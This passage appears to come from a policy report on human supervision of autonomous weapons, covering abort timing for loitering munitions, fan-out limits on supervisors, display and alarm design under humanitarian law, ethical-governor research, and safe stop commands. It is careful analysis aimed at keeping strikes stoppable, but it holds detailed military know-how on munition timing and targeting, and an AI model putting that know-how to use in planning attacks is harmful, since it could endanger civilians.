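How long a supervisor has to stop a missile depends largely on whether it can receive orders in flight. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes "fire-and-forget" missiles, which home in on a target without further help. If such a missile has no receiver, a supervisor cannot stop it after launch. A supervisor can stop a missile with a data link during flight, as long as it still has room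 to turn away or can destroy itself where the debris will do no harm.

Some weapons release smaller ones that choose their own targets. The American CBU-105, which CNAS reports was used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, is a guided dispenser that scatters 40 submunitions over a group of vehicles. Each submunition then picks its own vehicle. Unless every submunition has a receiver for abort commands, the last point at which a supervisor can stop all 40 is their release, before any has chosen a target.

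A loitering munition usually leaves the supervisor the most time to intervene. How late it can pull out of its dive depends on its speed, height, angle of dive and ability to turn. A steep, fast dive has to be aborted earlier. The manufacturer should use flight tests to establish the last point at which the munition can abort, flying it at the highest speed and steepest angle that the armed force will allow and carrying its full warhead.

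### When there are only seconds

Defence against missiles allows far less time. A missile flying at 300 m/s that a ship's radar first detects at 3,000 m arrives in 10 s. If the ship's gun has to hit it at least 600 m away to keep fragments off the deck, 8 s remain. The supervisor in the ambulance case needed 20 s just to assess and decide. Even if the supervisor noticed the missile as soon as the radar detected it and there were no radio delay, the decision would come 10 s after the missile struck.

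A person can respond to a prepared cue in 8 s, for example by pressing a button when the track matches a known airliner, but cannot weigh conflicting evidence in that time. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reports that crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system had only about 15 s to veto an engagement during the Iraq war. Patriots operating in veto mode shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The crews also had confusing displays and too little training, so more time alone might not have saved the aircraft.

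Short decision times do not always rule out human control. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, note that a fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range, relying entirely on sensors and computers, and they still consider the pilot to be in meaningful control. Their example is a fair objection to any rule that demands a fixed number of seconds. But the pilot is considering one target, and no missile is launched until the pilot decides to fire, whereas a supervisor in veto mode may be watching several weapons, each of which will fire unless the supervisor stops it in time.

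The time a supervisor needs also depends on how much is left to judge. If a commander has already established that no friendly or civilian aircraft will be in a sector, the supervisor of a ship's gun only has to watch for exceptions. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that some defensive functions may be too fast for a person to follow, and suggest separate rules for them. They would still require special design efforts, such as colour-coding incoming objects by how closely they resemble a known projectile. For these weapons, most of the legal judgement has to come before activation.

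### How many weapons one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can effectively operate the fan-out. The standard formula, as Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give it, is:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to restore it. If a robot runs alone for 180 s and then needs 20 s of attention, it takes up 20 s of every 200 s, a tenth of one person's time. One person can therefore run ten such robots, which is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one (180 ÷ 20 + 1 = 10).

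For a weapon in veto mode, neglect time means the interval between alerts that need a human judgement. This changes the meaning of "acceptable performance", because a munition that keeps destroying vehicles without supervision performs well by the usual measures even if one of them is an ambulance.

The formula assumes that the robots are alike and independent, that they never need attention at the same moment, and that the person notices at once when one does. It also leaves the person no free time, since ten robots that each take a tenth of the person's time fill all of it. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, seven robots would reach that limit.

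Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* points out that each interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because the person has to remember what every robot was doing and which controls apply. A designer therefore cannot time an operator with one munition and use the result to calculate how many that operator could handle.

Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to the formula:

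fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle waits when the operator is busy with another one or does not realise that it needs help. If each robot in the example waits 20 s on average, the fan-out falls from 10 to 5.5. The two researchers present even the revised figure as an upper limit, not a prediction.

Other researchers disagree about whether the original formula gives too high a number. In an experiment reported in *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found that the two most common models overestimate fan-out. They distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long the person thinks it can. The larger the difference, the fewer robots the person handles in practice. By contrast, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports simulations of robots surveying an area, in which the largest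 workable team always equalled or exceeded the fan-out. A survey robot that waits for its operator only loses time, so an extra robot can be worth having even if it is sometimes idle. But when a munition is diving on an ambulance, a delay before the operator attends to it can kill people.

For a supervisor with a veto, the longest wait therefore matters more than the average. If each of the four munitions raises an alert every 200 s, the workload is well within the formula's limit of ten munitions per supervisor. The supervisor can still save the ambulance if its alert waits no more than 13 s. It will wait longer than that if the supervisor began a 20 s assessment of another alert less than 7 s before the ambulance appeared on the screen. With three other munitions, the chance of this is about 10% (3 × 7 ÷ 200) if alerts arrive independently, so the supervisor would be too late to save about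 one ambulance in ten. In combat, alerts often will not arrive independently, because a convoy entering the area can trigger several munitions at once.

### What experiments have found

The best-known early comparison of approval and veto modes is by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), who had people control up to four simulated drones. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that, in this study and a 2004 follow-up, operators performed best, were most aware of the situation and trusted the system most in approval mode, and that they did worse with more automation. But they also warn that approval mode can overwhelm an operator with requests, and they cite later work in which veto mode improved performance at scheduling and carrying out tasks for several drones.

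In the nine studies that the review compares, the largest number of vehicles that one person handled ranged from 1 to 12. Where operators had some help with navigation and approved the machine's proposals, the maximum was usually four or five. It reached 8 to 12 only with more automation. The study closest to the ambulance case put the limit at eight munitions that search a wide area, but assumed that the munitions would detect targets and divide up the work without human help. Most of the studies relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable. The studies measured how many vehicles people kept working, not how many wrongful attacks they could have stopped.

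In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, twelve people each supervised four simulated drones that were attacking air defences, with one of four levels of automation. At the highest level, veto mode, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 s. Operators' failure to realise that a drone needed them accounted for 63% of the time drones spent waiting in the easier scenario and 72% in the harder one. Taking all waiting into account lowered the predicted fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on the level of automation. The reduction was smallest in veto mode, so automating the routine work reduced the problem but did not remove it.

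The percentages are rough because there were only three people at each level, but they suggest that the time allowed for noticing is the entry in the time budget most likely to be wrong. A designer can measure a radio delay to a fraction of a second, but an operator's failure to notice can last from seconds to minutes.

More recent work involves much larger groups. In November 2021 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final field exercise of a swarm programme at a US Army training site in Kentucky. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. One person wearing a virtual-reality headset directed a swarm of ground robots and drones through missions in a mock town. Body sensors and a computer model produced 12,181 usable estimates of workload, and only 3.2% indicated overload.

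This result does not mean that one person could supervise 100 autonomous weapons. The operator gave orders to groups of robots, such as to search a building, and software chose which robots went. When the operators had to pick individual robots, one of them felt "red lined". A supervisor who stops one munition out of many also has to pick out an individual machine. The robots recognised hostile fighters and non-combatants from printed tags, so nobody had to judge an ambiguous picture. Both operators had helped to develop the system.

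The exercise also showed that delays can be longer than planned for. At one point the robots' position reports arrived at least half a minute late, and an operator recalled that "we were flying blind". In the ambulance case, a further 30 s of downlink delay would bring the total to 64 s, and the supervisor would first see the ambulance 32 s after the munition had selected it.

A claim that a swarm had "one operator" can also leave out other people who helped run it. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the same programme, which divided the human work into five roles, including a commander, an operator who turned the plan into orders for the swarm, and an engineer who looked after the swarm's health. A claim about how many weapons one person can supervise should therefore list everyone else on duty and what they do.

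The number of weapons a supervisor oversees may also change during a mission, for instance when they take over another supervisor's munitions. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but a sudden increase of eight lowered it, and several participants described large increases as stressful. The task was much simpler than judging a target, but the finding is a reason to hand over munitions a few at a time. According to the paper, the number of drones a person can manage depends on the task, the controls and how the swarm behaves.

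### Choices when there is too little time

If the calculation shows that a stop would come too late, the armed force can change the timing in several ways, but each has a military disadvantage.

In **approval mode**, a late answer does not endanger the ambulance, because the munition waits for the supervisor's answer before attacking. In the case with two alerts, the munition would circle for 54 s and then receive a "no". The same wait can cause lawful attacks to fail. A troop carrier moving at 10 m/s travels 540 m in 54 s and may reach cover, while the circling munition uses fuel and stays visible to enemy gunners for longer. If the link is lost, the munition cannot attack at all.

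A supervisor can also approve an attack without exercising judgement. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American statement to the UN expert group that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little judgement, if any. A supervisor who has to answer four requests a minute may end up approving them reflexively.

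In approval mode, an operator may be too slow to stop a fast attack. Suppose that four missiles are each 10 s away from a ship, and a very quick operator approves one interception every 5 s. The second approval comes just as the missiles hit, so the ship has engaged only one of the four. CNAS explains that the Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis system have automatic modes to cope with raids that would overwhelm their operators. Requiring approval here would lead to the crew's deaths, even though the targets are missiles with nobody aboard.

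The argument is much weaker for the four munitions in the ambulance case. If they wait for human approval, a troop carrier may escape, but no missile will hit the people who launched them. An enemy that doesn't wait may still gain an advantage, especially where targets appear briefly and then hide. A commander who gives up approval mode for that reason accepts a greater risk to civilians in exchange for more hits, and should be able to justify this under the rules on precautions and proportionality. Where the delay is acceptable, approval mode is the better default for attacks in areas that civilians may enter.

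**A slower or longer approach** keeps veto mode but delays the last abort point. At 25 m/s the munition would need 80 s to cover the 2,000 m, which leaves the supervisor 77 s to order a stop if the abort still takes 3 s. Requiring the munition to circle for 30 s after selecting a target would also delay the last abort point. Either change would save the ambulance even if the supervisor dealt with two other alerts first. Both changes also give the target more time to move and the enemy more time to shoot the munition down, and some munitions can't fly as slowly as 25 m/s.

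**Assigning fewer weapons to each supervisor** shortens the queue. With one supervisor for each munition, the time needed returns to 34 s, but the force must train, protect and supply data to four supervisors instead of one. Alternatively, one supervisor could oversee all four munitions if a software lock let only one begin an attack at a time, but this would give up the surprise of a simultaneous strike. CNAS expects coordinated salvos to help overwhelm enemy defences, so for some missions the lock would remove much of the weapon's value.

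**Narrower targets and areas** reduce both the number of alerts and the work each one requires. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that when people have chosen the targets in advance, an operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. If that cuts the assessment from 15 s to 5 s, the supervisor needs 24 s for one alert and 34 s when another comes first. Both times fit within the 47 s. Excluding the road would have kept the ambulance out of the search area. However, with these limits the munitions will miss enemy vehicles that use the road or appear in unexpected places.

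Sometimes none of these changes makes a weapon both useful and stoppable, and the remaining choice is **not to use it**. The United States made this choice with the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a loitering weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. According to CNAS, it could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles, more than six times the area in the ambulance case. It passed its tests, but defence leaders worried that the risk of unintended engagements was too high, particularly with larger areas and longer searches. A data link could have let operators intervene, but it would have made the weapon more expensive and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit. The Pentagon never fielded the weapon, and gave up a way of finding launchers that fire and drive off before anyone can strike back.

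## Giving the supervisor the right information

In the ambulance case, the 15 s for assessing the target are of little use if the screen shows only a label. The display has to show the facts that determine whether an attack is lawful under IHL.

### What the display must show

| Information | Why the supervisor needs it | In the ambulance case |
|---|---|---|
| The selected target, with the evidence for it | Distinction; special protection of medical vehicles | A current picture, large enough to make out a red cross |
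| Other likely labels, and other targets within reach | Distinction; precautions in choosing a target | "Troop carrier 81%, ambulance 14%"; an enemy vehicle alone in a field |
| Protected sites and people nearby | Distinction; proportionality | A hospital at the end of the road |
| Expected civilian harm | Proportionality | The likely number of people within the blast radius, as a range |
| Signs of surrender or injury | Protection of soldiers who are out of the fight | People carrying a stretcher to the vehicle |
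| Changes since authorisation | Duty to cancel or suspend | "Ambulances reported on this road 12 minutes ago" |
| Breaches of set limits | The commander's orders | "Search period ended 2 minutes ago" |
| Age of the data | Duty to verify the target | "Picture 2 s old, traffic report 40 min old" |
| Time left to abort | Duty to cancel or suspend | A countdown in seconds |

The screen should show the other labels the system considered for a target. "Troop carrier, 81%" may seem fairly safe to a supervisor who can't see that the second most likely label is "ambulance". The screen should also show other possible targets, because Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers who can choose between several military objectives that offer a similar advantage to pick the one that endangers civilians least.

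The countdown should end at the last moment when the supervisor can order a stop in time. In the ambulance case, the last abort point comes 47 s after selection and the stop command takes 2 s to arrive, so the supervisor has until 45 s. A countdown to impact, at 50 s, would keep running for 5 s after it was too late to order a stop.

Each item also needs to show its age, since a picture without a time on it looks live. If a picture is 30 s old, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s has since travelled 300 m.

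A supervisor cannot read nine items in 15 seconds. The picture, the countdown and any warnings should stay in fixed places on the screen, and the supervisor should be able to open the rest with one action. The supervisor can study the hospitals, roads and limits before launch, when there is more time.

### What software can and cannot detect

Before it commits to an attack, the weapon can send the supervisor the target's picture, its position and the planned time of impact. This announcement is essential in veto mode, because a supervisor cannot object to an attack without knowing that it is coming. However, it does not correct the label if the weapon has misidentified the target. If the munitions can swap targets, every swap has to trigger a new announcement and a new countdown.

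Recognition software can also attach a confidence score to each label. The scores are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the labels given 90% confidence are correct. Most image recognition uses neural networks, programs that learn from examples. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2017 finding that modern networks are poorly calibrated and are often wrong when their scores are high. Even scores that are well calibrated overall can hide errors about protected vehicles. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 vehicles in an area are troop carriers and 10 are ambulances, and that the software labels all 1,000 "troop carrier" with 99% confidence. Its scores are perfectly calibrated even though it mislabels every ambulance. Testers therefore have to check the scores separately for ambulances, buses and other protected vehicles.

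A detector of unfamiliar inputs measures how far a sensor reading lies from the software's training examples. It might flag a combine harvester that resembles nothing in the training data, but it would probably miss the ambulance, which looks much like a troop carrier. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that such weapons must communicate uncertainty and ignorance as well as confidence, and that designers must program a suitable response to each. For example, a drone that normally relies on its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence may have to withdraw if it has only the camera left.

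Limit monitors compare the weapon's position, the time and the number of attacks with the limits the commander set. They can also check each target's distance from a list of hospitals, schools and other protected sites. Because they only compare numbers, they are the easiest of these tools to test. However, they detect only problems that someone anticipated and wrote down, and they fail if the weapon's estimate of its position is wrong, for instance because an enemy is interfering with satellite navigation.

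Designers can add a second classifier, a separate program that labels the same object. If each program mistakes 10% of ambulances for troop carriers and their errors are independent, both will mislabel only 1% of ambulances, but if they make the same errors, both will mislabel 10% and the second program won't help. Programs that use the same camera or learned from the same pictures are likely to share errors, so a better pair would use different sensors and training data from different sources. When the two disagree, the weapon should hold fire until the supervisor has looked at the object.

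An enemy can deceive several of these tools at once. Devitt describes a tank commander whose usually reliable data feed shows civilians in front of a target. The enemy planted false data, but civilians happen to be there. The commander is right only by luck, and on another day the same feed could falsely show an empty street. The display should therefore name the source of each item and mark anything that rests on a single source. The US Department of Defense already requires data sources that relevant personnel can audit.

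None of these tools can do much to assess proportionality. Software can estimate how many people are within the blast radius, but no sensor measures the military advantage, which depends on the commander's plan. Destroying a particular troop carrier may matter greatly during an assault on a bridge and very little the next day. IHL also gives no formula for weighing lives against advantage. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes a way of weighing proportionality against the protection of one's own forces. Its example assumes a weapon with trusted target recognition and reliable scores for both, but producing those scores is the hardest part. More modestly, the commander could set a maximum expected civilian harm for each type of target before launch, and the software could warn the supervisor when its estimate exceeds that maximum. The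 supervisor would still have to judge cases below the maximum, because the advantage may have shrunk since launch.

Sensors also miss anything out of view, such as patients inside a vehicle, a family in a cellar or a surrender that two officers have just agreed by radio. Other units, and liaison officers in contact with hospitals and relief organisations, therefore need a way to put a warning on the supervisor's map within seconds. The software should check every selected target against those warnings.

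### Arkin's ethical governor and later projects

The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an early system for building such checks into a weapon, with funding from the US Army. Its central part, the ethical governor, sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out. The governor holds a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a list of obligations stating what the mission requires the weapon to attack. It permits an attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. It then searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least civilian harm, and blocks the attack if that harm would still be too great for the target's military importance.

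In one simulation, the governor blocked an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because they were in a cemetery, which the rules protected as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment block and a parked taxi. The governor selected a release point that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi. A table matching levels of damage to levels of military importance allowed that risk. The researchers had invented the table's values for the demonstration, and in real use somebody would have to choose them for situations that nobody had yet seen.

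*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a responsibility advisor for the people in charge. Before a mission, the advisor checks the operator's identity and training date. It then presents the mission's obligations one at a time in plain language, with related cases from the news, followed by any prohibitions that have changed since the training. The operator must accept each one and then type their name to take responsibility.

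The advisor also handles overrides during the mission. To fire against a prohibition, two people must enter separate codes after seeing an explanation of each rule they are about to break, and the system then notifies military lawyers. One operator can stop an attack without a prior explanation. The authors suggest it may be wise to leave out the firing override, so that the system can err only by not firing.

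The paper's logic table needs correcting before anyone copies the design, because it treats an override as a switch that reverses the current permission. If the governor withdrew permission just before the operator's stop command took effect, the reversal would restore it, unless another safeguard prevented this. The paper's text describes a safer version, in which the stop command sets the permission to "false" whatever the governor has just done.

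The advisor was partly a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued that nobody could justly bear responsibility for a war crime by a fully autonomous weapon. Arkin and colleagues answer that people can explicitly accept responsibility at every step from writing the rules to launching the mission. But ticking a box proves at most that someone has read a rule, and it gives that person no control over what the sensors misidentify as a lawful target.

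Andreas Matthias raised the related problem that operators cannot predict what a learning machine will do. The 2009 paper replies that the governor's rules are readable and do not change during a mission. This reply does not cover the recognition software that gives the governor its facts, and that software now usually depends on machine learning. In the ambulance case, the governor would have a rule against attacking medical vehicles, but would apply it only if the software had recognised the vehicle as an ambulance. Because the software has labelled it "armoured vehicle", the governor would permit the attack.

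Peter Asaro and Noel Sharkey object more broadly that machines cannot reason about necessity, distinction and proportionality as IHL requires. Devitt reports this argument for a ban, but also asks whether it would be wrong for a projectile to abort by itself when a child walks into the target building. Her example is the best argument for a governor, because one that can only withhold fire can save people the supervisor has missed without understanding the law. A governor becomes dangerous if the commander treats its permission to fire as proof that an attack is lawful.

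There is little evidence that the advisor works. In the feasibility test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user and confirmed that the right warnings appeared in two scenarios. The test did not measure whether real operators made better decisions. Arkin told the science writer Hyman that researchers on such projects get little or no feedback from the Defense Department, and he did not know whether it intended to use the design.

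DARPA returned to the subject with a programme called ASIMOV. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes it as a 24-month programme. According to DARPA (2024), seven contractors are developing ways to measure how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to carry it out. The programme does not build weapons or their software. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

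Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose a score for this purpose in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean it improves on that minimum. Letters can record abilities that go beyond the law. Devitt recalls a case that shows why someone might want such abilities. An Afghan girl herding goats circled an American sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not shoot her, but a weapon that applied only the law might have.

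*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), by a DARPA-funded team that includes the contractor Kitware, gives the most concrete result. The team used a simulator from Duality AI, which has announced that it is a partner of two ASIMOV teams (Duality AI, 2025). They tested a simulated drone that searched for targets such as a mobile radar, in 215 versions of a scenario with civilians nearby. The drone classified enemies and civilians well and usually completed its mission. But it did poorly at holding back from marking targets close to bystanders, even in easy versions, and the researchers concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. A supervisor should not assume that software takes civilians into account just because it has drawn boxes around them on the screen.

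The benchmark reports the difficulty of the tests that the drone passed and the share of tests that it passed. A reviewer needs both numbers because the difficulty score alone can make a failure look like progress. In the team's worked example, failing an easy test raises the difficulty score from 30 to 50, because the failed test drops out of the calculation, while the share passed falls from 100% to 66%.

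### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 engagement in 200 is unlawful, and that an alarm goes off in 90% of unlawful engagements and 5% of lawful ones. Only about 8% of the alarms would be correct, even though the error rates seem low.

Of 20,000 engagements, 100 are unlawful and 19,900 are lawful. The alarm goes off for 90 of the unlawful ones and 995 (5%) of the lawful ones. Of these 1,085 alarms, 90 (8.3%) are correct. Most are false because lawful engagements far outnumber unlawful ones.

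The alarm is still useful. An engagement that triggers it is about 17 times as likely to be unlawful as the average one, and the supervisor has to look closely at only 5% of engagements instead of all of them. An engagement that doesn't trigger it is very likely to be lawful, but not certain to be, since 10 of the 18,915 engagements without an alarm are unlawful, or about 1 in 1,900.

The share of real alarms also depends on where the unit uses the weapon. On a road full of refugees, where 1 engagement in 20 might be unlawful, about half of the warnings from the same alarm would be real. In a nearly empty desert, where 1 in 2,000 might be unlawful, fewer than 1% would be real. A manufacturer's figure for the share of real alarms therefore means little without the share of test engagements that were unlawful.

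Engineers can change the alarm's threshold. Lowering it catches more unlawful engagements but causes more false alarms. The middle row below repeats the example, and the other two rows are further illustrations.

| Threshold | Unlawful engagements caught | Unlawful engagements missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 3,980 | 2.4% |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 995 | 8.3% |
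| High | 70 | 30 | about 100 | 41% |

The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed unlawful strike is than a false alarm. If it is 100 times as bad, the medium threshold is best, with a weighted error total of 1,995 (10 × 100 + 995), compared with 4,080 for the low threshold and about 3,100 for the high one. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the low threshold is best, and if it is 10 times as bad, the high one is. An engineer who sets the threshold has in effect chosen this ratio, often without noticing. The commander should choose it openly, with legal advice.

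How much a false alarm matters also depends on what the alarm does. If it only shows a warning on the screen, the weapon will attack anyway unless the supervisor responds in time. A safer design switches any engagement that triggers the alarm to approval mode and leaves the rest in veto mode. With the medium threshold, about 1 attack in 20 would wait for the supervisor's answer, and the rest would go ahead without delay. The 10 unlawful engagements that the alarm misses would still go ahead unless the supervisor noticed them unaided.

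Designers can also grade the alarms. Suppose the software sorts the 1,085 alarms into 120 marked "urgent", of which 60 are real, and 965 marked "check", of which 30 are real. The supervisor can then give most attention to the urgent group. But a third of the unlawful engagements that the alarm caught are in the "check" group, so those alarms have to stay on.

The software should put the alert with the earliest deadline first as long as the supervisor can deal with every alert in time. When there is time for only some of them, it should rank them by the probability that the attack is unlawful and the number of people at risk. Ranking by probability alone can make the supervisor miss a deadline unnecessarily. Suppose that one alert has a 50% chance of being real with 60 s left to abort, and another has a 3% chance with 25 s left. Each takes 20 s to judge, and a stop command takes another 2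 s to arrive. If the supervisor starts with the more probable alert, a stop command for the other would arrive after 42 s, which is too late. In the opposite order, the commands would arrive after 22 s and 42 s, both in time.

### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

Many designers hope that people will catch more of a machine's mistakes if the display explains its choices. The influential early experiment in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) encouraged this hope. Participants directed uncrewed vehicles with the help of software that recommended a plan and a backup. They completed eight missions at each of three levels of detail about the software's reasoning. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as new intelligence. With more detail,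 participants performed better and trusted the software more, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload.

The most important measure of a supervisor's display is how often people using it reject wrong advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) measured this with 131 students, who had 25 seconds to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles should carry out a mission. The software's recommendation was right 75% of the time. A more detailed display used bar charts to show how the software had scored each vehicle, so that a careful reader could spot its errors. With this display, the students accepted correct advice more often (91% of the time instead of 86%) and decided about a second faster, but they did not reject wrong advice more often.

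About half of the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew to mean 90% and 60%. This made no difference overall, but within this group, students rejected 74% of wrong recommendations when the software was somewhat confident and only 64% when it was highly confident. A confidence score therefore helps people catch mistakes when the software's confidence is low but makes them more likely to miss mistakes when it is high, and it may well be high when the software is wrong about the ambulance.

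In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. People saw either a written explanation, separate assessments based on the car's photographs and on its specifications, both, or neither. The table shows how often people rejected wrong advice in the two experiments.

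| Experiment | What the display added | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Detail about the software's reasoning | 72% | 73% |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Confidence rating | 73% | 72% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Written explanation | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Two separate assessments, all cases | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Two separate assessments that agreed | 37.5% | 25.0% |
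| Mishra and colleagues | Two separate assessments that disagreed | 46.2% | 46.7% |

The small changes from explanations and confidence ratings could easily be due to chance. The separate assessments made people worse at catching errors, and the harm came from cases where the two agreed. People treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that the system was right equally often whether or not the assessments agreed. Both assessments came from the same AI model, so they could share its errors. The second classifier could do similar harm, because a supervisor who sees that two programs agree on "troop carrier" may stop looking for the red cross.

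Overall accuracy can hide this harm. In the used-car experiment, explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points, mainly because people agreed more often with a system that was usually right. Overall accuracy would be more misleading with weapons, because if 1 engagement in 200 is unlawful, a supervisor who never objects is right 99.5% of the time.

Other recent experiments had similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), AI-written explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations raised people's average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 without making them more accurate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not change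 people's confidence or how much they thought they relied on the AI, but people were more confident when the system reported high certainty.

Experience with AI may matter too. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases in which a wrong AI suggestion contradicted a person's first choice. When the suggestion came with a text explanation, people without AI experience switched to it 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with it.

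The question-answering experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* is one encouraging exception, because explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. This fits how Mishra and colleagues interpret their own result, which is that their explanations described how the system had reached its answer but added no evidence about the car. A sentence about why a weapon's software chose "troop carrier" would probably help the supervisor less than an enlarged picture of the vehicle's side or a report that ambulances are using the road.

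Removing the machine's recommendation could make supervisors slower and less accurate. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) had 142 students choose between uncrewed vehicles, with recommendations in half of the missions. The recommendations made their choices faster and more accurate, but made them worse at noticing when the system's own information was wrong. Extra information improved their choices significantly only when it came with a recommendation. In veto mode the weapon has already selected a target, so a designer cannot remove the recommendation entirely. The display could show the picture a few seconds before the label, and the ambulance case has 13 s to spare. None of these experiments tested that arrangement, so an armed force would have to test it with its own supervisors.

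All these participants judged cars, questions or routine missions, and in the two experiments in the table the advice was wrong one time in four. Supervisors who see one unlawful engagement in every 200 have far less practice at spotting them. Even so, the results are a good reason not to count an explanation or a confidence score as a safeguard until tests show that supervisors reject more unlawful engagements with it than without it.

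Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining the conflict and what it means for the system's reliability. In the ambulance case, the warning might read: "Heat sensor: troop carrier. Camera: possible red cross. In tests, the heat sensor was wrong in 4 of 10 such conflicts." Next to the warning, the supervisor would see the picture, with the possible cross enlarged, and the seconds left to stop the attack.

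## Building stop commands that work

A supervisor who has recognised the ambulance needs a command that reaches the munition in time and leaves it in a safe state. Cutting the munition's power would be unsafe because it would fall with a live warhead. Designers therefore need to provide several kinds of stop command and decide beforehand what the weapon does after each.

### What state each stop leaves the weapon in

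| Command | What it stops | State of the weapon afterwards | What cutting the power could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject target | One engagement | Searching again, with this object off limits | Waste a working munition and drop it near the ambulance |
| Divert or disarm | A munition already in its dive | Flying clear, or falling with a warhead that will not explode | Leave it falling along much the same path, still armed |
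| Hold fire | All attacks by one weapon | Powered and reporting, but unable to attack | Crash an aircraft, or leave a gun loaded |
| Return to approval mode | Attacks that no human has approved | Searching and proposing targets | Deprive the unit of the weapon's sensors |
| Halt the group | All attacks by every weapon under the supervisor | All holding, at separate heights | Scatter live warheads over the area |

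*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) quotes the European Union's AI Act, which requires that overseers can stop high-risk systems "in a safe state". The Act does not cover military systems, but the phrase suits a weapon's specification. For a machine-gun turret, a safe state means a disconnected trigger, a barrel pointing away from people and no round in a hot chamber, where the heat might set it off. For a munition in flight, it means keeping enough height, power and control to reach somewhere harmless.

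A rejection has to last, because a munition that goes back to searching may select the same ambulance ten seconds later if the vehicle still fits the target profile. The software should put that vehicle off limits, keep tracking it and pass the rejection to the other three munitions. If all four lose sight of it, the area they need to avoid grows with time. At 10 m/s, the ambulance could be anywhere within 600 m of where it was last seen after a minute, so the munitions should not attack any vehicle in that circle until a person has looked again.

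Some loitering munitions already let an operator call off an attack in flight. AeroVironment, for example, advertises a "wave-off" function for its Switchblade. When it is too late to divert, a munition may still be able to disarm its warhead. If diverting takes 3 s and disarming takes 0.5 s, the last abort point in the ambulance case is 47 s for diverting and 49.5 s for disarming. A disarmed 10 kg munition would still hit the ambulance at 40 m/s, with about the energy of a one-tonne car at 14 km/h, and would leave explosives on the road, but this would be much less harmful than an explosion. One button should make the munition divert if it can and disarm if it can't, so that the supervisor doesn't have to choose under pressure. This requires a fuze that can return to a safe state after arming.

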